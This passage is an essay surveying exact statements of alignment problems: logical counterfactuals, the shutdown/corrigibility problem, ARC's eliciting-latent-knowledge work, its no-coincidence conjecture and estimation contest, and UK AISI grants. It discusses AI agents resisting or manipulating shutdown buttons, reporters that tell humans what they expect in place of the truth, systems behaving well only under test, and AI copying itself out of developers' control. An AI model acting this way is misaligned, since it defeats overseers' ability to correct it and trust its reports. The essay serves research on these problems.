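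At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, a participant proposed a more formal check, testing candidates against the axioms that David Galles and Pearl gave for causal counterfactuals, but the field doesn't seem to have adopted these axioms as a requirement. Without a requirement, it's easy to design a formalism that avoids any one problem case. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the five-and-ten problem arises only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and that it isn't particularly hard to invent a formalism without that bug. That may be right, but we would still need a way to tell whether the new formalism is any good.

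Later statements of the problem haven't filled the gap. Wei Dai's 2019 post *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* lists it only as "Logical counterfactuals". The comment announcing that the site had curated the post suggested that more detail on each point would probably improve it. In the 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai gives more detail, asking how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals and whether the definitions "actually lead to reasonable decisions".

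The second half of that question is a test of sorts, but people disagree about which decisions are reasonable. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy of yourself, so readers would disagree about whether an account of counterfactuals that recommends cooperation passes Dai's test.

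### Whether there is a correct notion

Soares and Fallenstein make the best case that there is a correct notion of logical counterfactuals. A program playing against its copy might reason that the copy will cooperate with some fixed probability p. It then expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects and gets 1. But this calculation holds the copy's choice fixed while varying the program's own, although the two can't differ. The program should conclude that if it defected, both would defect. Using the wrong notion of "would" loses the program money, which suggests that the choice of notion isn't just a matter of taste.

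Soares and Fallenstein also point out that some claims about impossible situations seem true. For example, if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose answers are easy to check were also easy to solve), much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This would still seem true even if someone proved that P doesn't equal NP. They tried to capture such claims with a diagram of which facts depend on which, but couldn't say how to draw it. The diagram would have to show that two programs are the same algorithm even when written in different languages, and also cover an opponent who copies you only 80% of the time. They concede that their questions may not be meaningful and that a satisfactory general method may not exist.

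The opposing view is that a counterfactual depends on what the person asking wants to hold fixed. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what would have been true if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian, or Verdi French, and nothing about the two men settles which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Quine thought that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a systematic analysis of counterfactuals. The five-and-ten problem gives this view some support. Whoever writes it down has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so that a different agent can be substituted. The right answer looks obvious because of that division, which the agent itself has no access to. Demski and Garrabrant take this seriously but don't think it settles the question, because intelligent agents do something when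 they make decisions, and nobody can yet say what it is.

Nobody in alignment theory seems to defend exactly this view. The closest is a theory of Eisenstat's, which Demski describes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, in which counterfactuals depend on the agent's own beliefs. It is modeled on probability theory, whose founders got further by asking which beliefs are coherent than they would have by asking which are correct. Its one basic rule is that if the agent does take an action, what it thought would happen must match what does happen. The agent is otherwise free to choose its counterfactual beliefs, so it can pass Troll Bridge by continuing to believe that crossing would be fine, even within an argument that assumes a proof to the contrary.

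Demski thinks this permits too much, and illustrates why with a version of Newcomb's problem. A small box contains $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in a large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one. The agent may believe that the contents are already fixed and that taking both boxes always adds a dollar. If it takes only the large box and gets $10, it concludes that both boxes would have paid $11. It never sees the outcome it rejected, so experience can't correct this belief. Demski also argues that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, and he reports that Eisenstat came to agree.

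Demski now wants the two kinds of expectation to match in real situations without logic forcing them to match everywhere, so that the Troll Bridge proof fails. In 2021 he considered the problem "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out. But he admitted that he had not constructed such a theory, and he listed many open questions.

### Doing without counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thinks the field should stop looking for a theory of logical counterfactuals. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she argues that there may be no good theory to find, because anyone who reasons about an impossible world for long enough will reach a contradiction. She previously held that there is no fact about what would have happened, only an agent's uncertainty before it acts. That view makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, and it does not solve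 the problem of spurious proofs.

Her newer proposal concerns policies, which are plans for responding to every observation. Suppose a robot reads its own program, A, and then does X. If it had done Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, so it would not have read A. This imagined world is unusual but contains no contradiction. A spurious proof starts from the fact that program A does X, but that fact is irrelevant here because the robot in the imagined world runs a different program.

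Demski objected that such worlds might be too unusual to learn from. Suppose an agent has found over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which someone built it to go right despite all that experience. If some of those strange worlds have enormous rewards, going right may look attractive, and the agent may keep doing it. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to maximise its reward choosing the lower one. She agreed that her theory isn't worked out, but she thinks it has a better chance than one about impossible worlds.

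A simpler way to use policies is to ask how well each possible policy would do in this world, without mentioning the agent's own program. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers whenever the world responds only to what the agent does. He set it aside because he wanted to understand agents that can work out by logic that another program is a copy of themselves. The shortcut solves five-and-ten easily but does not cover the case that Soares and Fallenstein care about most.

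Other designs might make the question unnecessary in practice. In the comments on his post, Demski says he finds it quite plausible that learning methods such as Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism will handle problems like Troll Bridge, because they eventually discard hypotheses that lead to failure. He doubts only that they would explain what the correct reasoning is. This may be enough for someone who wants an AI system that behaves well, but not for someone who agrees with Demski and Garrabrant that the point is to understand agency.

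Kosoy and Dai disagree about how much progress there has been. When Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that most of his problems were wide open, Kosoy answered that all of them reduce to two pieces of unfinished work in her theory. Dai, who had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, hadn't studied the mathematics in detail and stood by his description. They had no agreed test for a solution, so they could rely on little besides their own sense of which approaches tend to work out.

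### The comparison with 1936

Before 1936, nobody could have proved Hilbert's tenth problem unsolvable, because nobody had defined "process". Similarly, nobody can prove Taylor's suspicion that no account of logical counterfactuals is possible without first saying what an account must achieve.

Mathematicians in 1900 would have recognised the process Hilbert wanted in his tenth problem if someone had shown it to them. Researchers on counterfactuals could be given a correct theory and not know it, because they agree that an agent should take a $10 bill over a $5 bill, but not about Newcomb's problem, the game against a copy or Troll Bridge.

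For definitions of counterfactuals to converge as those of algorithms did, people would have to develop them from different starting points, such as proof search, causal diagrams and learning from experience. Someone would then have to prove that the definitions lead to the same actions across a wide range of problems, including problems nobody had in mind when writing them. Agreement on the five-and-ten problem alone would be weak evidence of convergence, since everyone designs their theory to get it right.

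So far there are only hints that independent approaches are converging. Soares and Fallenstein say that Dai and Yudkowsky independently had the idea that an agent should reason as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm, which would also fix the choices of its copies. Kosoy says that some of her agents, which start from their most optimistic hypotheses and work downwards, are "pretty similar" to agents that search for proofs of the best outcome first. Neither case comes with an equivalence theorem like the one in Turing's appendix, and most of these researchers read one another's work, so they could easily have missed the same problem. If Eisenstat's analogy with probability is right, researchers may never converge on one method for working out what would have happened. They might instead agree on a few axioms, as mathematicians did with Kolmogorov's. Two agents could then satisfy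 all the axioms and still disagree about the bridge.

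## Alignment problems posed as theorems, contests and grants

Disagreements like the one about the troll's bridge are easier to settle when someone has written down what a solution must do. LessWrong's tag for open problems in alignment is only for problems that are "relatively crisply stated, unsolved, and considered important". Few entries on the embedded agency list clearly meet the first criterion, though at least a narrow version of corrigibility does.

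### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Corrigibility is the entry about getting an agent to accept changes to itself. Three years before the list appeared, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong had published a small, exact version of it in a 2015 paper called "Corrigibility". Their agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions: U_N scores its normal work, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. The problem is to combine the two into one utility function that makes the agent

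- shut down if someone presses the button;
- leave people free to press it;
- never press it itself or trick anyone into pressing it;
- build the same obedience into any system it creates;
- otherwise do its normal work well.

The obvious combination uses U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. This gives the agent a reason to stop people from pressing the button if it expects a higher score from working than from shutting down, and a reason to press it itself if it expects a lower one.

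Armstrong's idea was to compensate the agent for a press, with a bonus of exactly

θ = E(U_N | no press) − E(U_S | press),

where E is the expected value given what the agent does first. If the chance of a press is p, the agent's overall expectation is

(1 − p) E(U_N | no press) + p [E(U_S | press) + θ] = E(U_N | no press).

The chance p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely.

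The agent can still gain by influencing when someone presses the button. For example, an agent might run a farm whose harvest is worth 10 in good weather and 0 in bad, with each equally likely. If the button has nothing to do with the weather, the agent expects 5. If it can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the weather is bad, the button goes unpressed only in good weather, so the agent expects 10. This fault, known as managing the news, violates the condition about tricking people into pressing the button. The agent also calculates as if nobody will ever press the button, so it would use no resources to make its successors obey the button.

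Soares and his co-authors concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their conditions. Anyone who could follow the algebra could check this negative result without sharing MIRI's research taste.

### Philosophers and the shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the problem in "The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). An early version was part of his entry in the AI Alignment Awards, a contest with the shutdown problem as one of its two questions. He proved three theorems showing that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

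A simplified case shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent would rather earn 11 than 10 if it keeps running. To have no interest in the button, it would have to be indifferent between shutting down and each of these outcomes. But in the standard theory of choice, two options that are each exactly as good as a third are as good as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for 11. So it can be indifferent to shutdown at no more than one level of earnings. At every other level it cares whether someone presses the button, and it may give up some earnings to influence that. Patience makes this worse because an agent that values the distant future has more to gain or lose from being switched off.

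Theorems like these also show which assumptions one might drop. Thornley drops completeness, the assumption that for any two outcomes an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Philosophers had argued for decades that people don't satisfy it. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose if the law firm adds $100 to the salary, so they were never exactly indifferent. Thornley wants an agent with a similar gap in its preferences, one that ranks two outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It prefers a payoff of 11 to one of 10 over the same period but has no preference about how long the period is, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to change when it shuts down.

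Thornley and several co-authors then trained simple agents to behave like this. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds where they could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently at each length and to choose between lengths roughly at random. The experiment answered a definite question, though its agents were very different from a language model.

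Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, also philosophers, gave up a different condition. In "Shutdown-seeking AI" they propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which does useful work so that its operators will shut it down. If such an agent escaped control, it would shut itself down. But it might also misbehave to frighten people into shutting it down, which is the kind of manipulation the 2015 paper was meant to exclude.

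These philosophers disagree about which condition to drop but can agree on which conditions a proposal meets. Researchers on logical counterfactuals have no comparable set of conditions for judging proposals. The mathematics does not show whether the grid-world method would work on a powerful system, though, and the 2018 entry covers every kind of correction, not only shutdown.

### The diamond in the vault

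The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, tried a different way of making a problem exact. Its first report, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, appeared that December. It posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when its ordinary outputs don't reveal it.

The report's example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system operates the locks and other defences, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system includes a predictor trained to predict what the camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the predictor would correctly predict an image of a diamond. Its internal model of the vault might well include the theft, but people watching the screen wouldn't know about it.

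The natural remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers for the cases they understand, but at least two kinds of reporter would match all those answers. One translates the information in the predictor's internal state into words, while the other works out what a person watching the screen would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and those cases can't be in the training data because nobody knows the right answers. The problem is to find a training method that produces the translator.

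ARC judged proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder describes a training method. The breaker then describes a scenario, covering both the world and the trained system, in which the method produces the wrong reporter. The scenario has to be consistent and reasonably plausible, but it doesn't have to be likely. If the builder can't repair the method, the proposal fails.

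For example, the builder might penalise complicated reporters, reasoning that a translator doesn't need a model of human psychology. The breaker replies that the predictor may represent vaults using concepts very different from ours. Translating those concepts could then require a more complicated reporter than imitating a person would, so the penalty would favour the imitator.

This rule lets someone who has never run an experiment show that an idea fails. It is much less useful for showing that an idea works, because a proposal may survive only because the breaker wasn't clever enough. Dehn's answer to Hilbert's third problem was a proof, so its correctness didn't depend on how hard his critics had tried to refute it.

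### Paying for proposals

In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest for ELK proposals, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. ARC received 197 entries and awarded $274,000 in total, giving 32 entries between $5,000 and $20,000 each and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC still regarded the problem as unsolved.

The contest shows that a clear problem statement can attract outsiders quickly. People with no connection to ARC could read one long report and, a few weeks later, submit ideas its staff thought worth paying for. But ARC paid for promising ideas, whereas the Clay Institute pays only for solutions. Winning a prize for an idea the judges already know how to break brings far less standing than solving one of Hilbert's problems.

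*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor's trouble turning ELK into experiments on current models, though the problem made sense to the visitor philosophically. ARC's agenda has since changed. When it announced a later contest in 2026, it described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda.

One idea that grew out of this work was to look at why the diamond appears on the screen. Normally it appears because it is in the vault. If researchers could write down an explanation of why the predictor normally succeeds, they could notice when the diamond appeared for some other reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It makes sense only if such explanations exist, and ARC stated that belief in a form that could turn out to be false.

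### A conjecture about coincidences

The belief resembles the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians are confident that it does. If 3 turned out to account for 11% of the digits, they would expect there to be a reason.

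Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns this into a statement about reversible circuits. A circuit here takes a string of bits (zeros and ones) and produces another of the same length, and it is reversible if every gate in it can run backwards. Different inputs then always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that

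no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- if P(C) is true, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

For n = 10, a circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have this property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. That circuit has an obvious structure, and the conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature that can be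 described briefly enough for V to check.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, a short proof shows this. Most computer scientists think that claim is false. Requiring only 99% lets V accept a circuit on good evidence that falls short of proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has about a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, but it may be unable to tell them from the ones that don't.

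ARC needed several attempts to reach this wording. It started with circuits that have a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. V could pass that test without any advice by trying a few random inputs. The coincidence also wasn't surprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant. ARC next tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Random trials no longer helped, because one could try inputs for a very long time without finding an all-zero output, but random circuits of this kind still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to fix that problem too. ARC says it would revise the wording again if someone found another trivial solution.

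The conjecture is relevant to alignment because a trained neural network does far better on its training data than a random network would, which is also a kind of outrageous coincidence. ARC hopes to find a complete explanation of this success in some formal language. People might not be able to read the explanation, but an algorithm could use it to detect anomalies or estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Some researchers shared ARC's intuition that such explanations exist and others didn't, but they had little to argue about while the claim was informal. If the conjecture is false, ARC says, it may lose faith in the idea and change direction.

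### Why the conjecture may stay open

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone will soon. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a refutation would also prove that P is not equal to NP, another Millennium Problem. The post also shows that, under one extra assumption, the 99% can be raised almost to the share of circuits that lack the property. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

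ARC doesn't expect a proof either. It thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The conjecture could therefore end up undecided, like the continuum hypothesis. ARC still thinks it's realistic to find a particular V that very probably works.

There has been some progress on the conjecture's assumption that the property is rare among random circuits. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that the conjecture would have to be abandoned if it weren't. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a recent proof that random reversible circuits have nearly independent outputs, which makes the property rare. They also take a first step from circuits towards neural networks by showing that a wide, deep network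 with random weights gives nearly independent outputs only if its activation function (the rule each artificial neuron applies to its input) averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only after about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. For networks that meet the condition, they suggest a new coincidence, that no input in some chosen set makes every output negative.

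Dunbar and Aaronson came from the University of Texas, so the conjecture reached a university computer science department within months. The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 but hadn't worked on it directly for a while, even though its belief in its agenda rests partly on the conjecture. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account of the agenda from 2026, says that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying and using structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

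### A target with a score

By then ARC had a more practical goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent things go wrong together, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random tests to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results. ARC wants algorithms that find and use this kind of structure in a network.

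The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the claim that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random testing. For instance, in the time it takes to run the network 100 times, the algorithm should produce an estimate at least as accurate as the average of 100 random runs. The algorithm also receives a short explanation of the network's structure. The center noticed that its first version of the principle had a trivial solution, because the explanation could contain the answer. In the repaired version, the algorithm must answer a question chosen at random from a family too large for a short explanation to list every answer.

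The principle requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a term that is still undefined but roughly means that it mustn't assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour it has seen. Suppose the algorithm runs a network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time, but its explanation suggests that the average output is 0. A statistician would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, unless there is a structural reason to expect a different average. The rule is meant for systems that may behave well only when they are being tested, though it looks perverse in this example.

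In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned part of this goal into a competition. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for an algorithm that takes the weights of a small random neural network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs. The networks initially had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. The entry with the lowest squared error within a fixed computing limit wins, and entrants may use any method, including random sampling. ARC already had methods that beat random sampling on very wide networks, but they broke down as networks got deeper.

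A computer could score every entry, so this competition didn't need a breaker. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked. It thought some of its core problems might now be solved by making repeated small improvements on a well-defined measure, which language models were quickly getting better at. It wasn't sure that anyone would learn general lessons from a program written mostly by a model.

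*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods published in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, mentions an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten his own. Almost none of the 864 had a public explanation. The survey attributes this to the prizes, arguing that "score prizes reward silence" while prizes for contributions reward publishing. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase carried $50,000 in prizes and the second $100,000, with separate awards for contributions to the community and to the algorithms. When the second phase opened, the organisers were still re-evaluating entries from the first.

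The measurable target therefore produced a lot of improvement but not much shared understanding.

### Government money for open problems

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to attract researchers with grants, with about £15 million from the British government and a group of partners. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers, and the institute had announced a first round of 60 grants. The problem areas include complexity theory, cryptography, economics, cognitive science and learning theory, so specialists can start from a subject they already know, as they could with Hilbert's list.

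In the learning theory agenda, UK AISI separates established problems from new ones on which it knows of no earlier work. The problems vary in precision about as much as Hilbert's did. One is to find a computable way of weighting hypotheses, favouring simple ones, under which an agent can find its best plan in time polynomial in the length of the descriptions. A proof could settle this once someone has fixed the definitions. Another, to explain what role random noise plays in the standard training method, is closer to a research programme.

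In a third kind of entry, the researcher has to supply the exact statement. In debate, where AI systems argue before a judge, people hope that false arguments are harder to keep consistent than true ones. The agenda suggests that as debaters have to obey more rules, the space of possible false arguments shrinks faster than the space of true ones. The task is to formalise this claim and test it. Grad did similar work on Hilbert's question about gases, though nobody had listed it as a task.

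The agenda also shows how a precise guarantee can fall short. Under certain assumptions, one form of debate gives honest answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases. That may be enough for homework help, but not where one mistake could be disastrous, such as when a system doing AI research might copy itself out of its developers' control. UK AISI asks for ways to limit what a system can do in the cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

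It is too early to judge the project by its results. A grant gives a researcher time and some respectability, which MIRI's entries never gave anyone outside its circle. But the funders have to decide in advance which proposals look promising, and the sixty funded projects may not all solve their problems.

### Open problems about AIXI

A doctoral student in agent foundations, supervised by Marcus Hutter and Ming Li, made a cheaper attempt by posting a list of open problems about AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that exists outside its world. He favoured problems with a clear and tractable connection to alignment or some bearing on human rationality. He wrote the list for any decent mathematician willing to do some reading.

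Most of the problems are definite. For example, mathematicians rank uncomputable things by how far they are from being computable, and one problem is to find exactly where AIXI falls in one such ranking. It is known to be above the first level and no higher than the fourth. Close approximations to AIXI are only on the second level, where a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. The author marked several entries as done or mostly done, chiefly through his own work, so the list also records progress, unlike Demski and Garrabrant's.

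He thinks that people in AI safety dismiss AIXI too quickly because it isn't embedded in its world. He compares it to the Riemann integral, an early definition of area that mathematicians had to understand thoroughly before Lebesgue could improve on it. His list of exact problems doesn't cover embedded versions of AIXI, where he writes that his thinking is too exploratory for explicit mathematical questions. This would probably not surprise Demski and Garrabrant, who expect the existing concepts to fail at this point.

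### Whether exact problems miss the point

The main objection to all these efforts is that someone could solve the exact problem without making progress on alignment. ARC has run into the crudest form of this several times. A few random inputs would have satisfied its first circuit conjecture, and an explanation containing the answer would have satisfied its first matching sampling principle. ARC also warned that entrants in its competition could cheat by tampering with the program that counts their computing steps. But these loopholes are as much an argument for exact statements as against them. ARC found two of them by checking what its own wording allowed, which is impossible for a problem with no fixed wording.

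The objection is harder to answer when the solution is honest but the problem is the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began by asking how to learn whether a diamond is really in a vault. Its later questions were each more exact but further from that original problem. To win the 2026 competition, entrants must estimate the average output of a random network, which has no knowledge to elicit. ARC calls this a bet that methods for random networks can be adapted at each step of training until they work on trained ones. If that fails, the winning algorithms may still be useful, but they won't have helped with the original problem.

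Some central questions have stayed informal. The personal account from Alignment Research Center reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly set aside for now. It calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the agenda. One technical difficulty there, which no contest or theorem has addressed, is how to reward a system for making the world better by the user's own standards without also rewarding it for making the user believe it has.

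The objection is weaker against the shutdown problem, whose conditions describe behaviour that people want from an AI system. A method that met them in a powerful system would be useful even if it did nothing else. It would not be enough to make the system safe, because an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button could still do a lot of damage before anyone decided to press it.

Supporters of exact problems can reply that failed attempts are informative too. Thornley's theorems show which assumptions to attack, and the ELK contest's 197 proposals yielded a smaller number of known obstacles. ARC also said, before anyone knew the answer, that a refutation of its conjecture might make it change course, which MIRI never said about its own list. I would discount that statement somewhat, because ARC also reserves the right to reword the conjecture if it fails for an uninteresting reason,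 and ARC would decide which reasons are uninteresting.

Hilbert's list carried the same risk. Kolmogorov and Arnold answered the thirteenth problem as he had worded it, and many mathematicians decided that he must have meant something else. This did no harm, because mathematicians gained a good theorem and could keep working on the other reading for as long as they liked. People who expect powerful AI systems soon can't be as relaxed about solving the wrong version first. The same ARC researcher thinks it will be years before anyone can test whether ARC's tools could train a system to serve its users' considered wishes.
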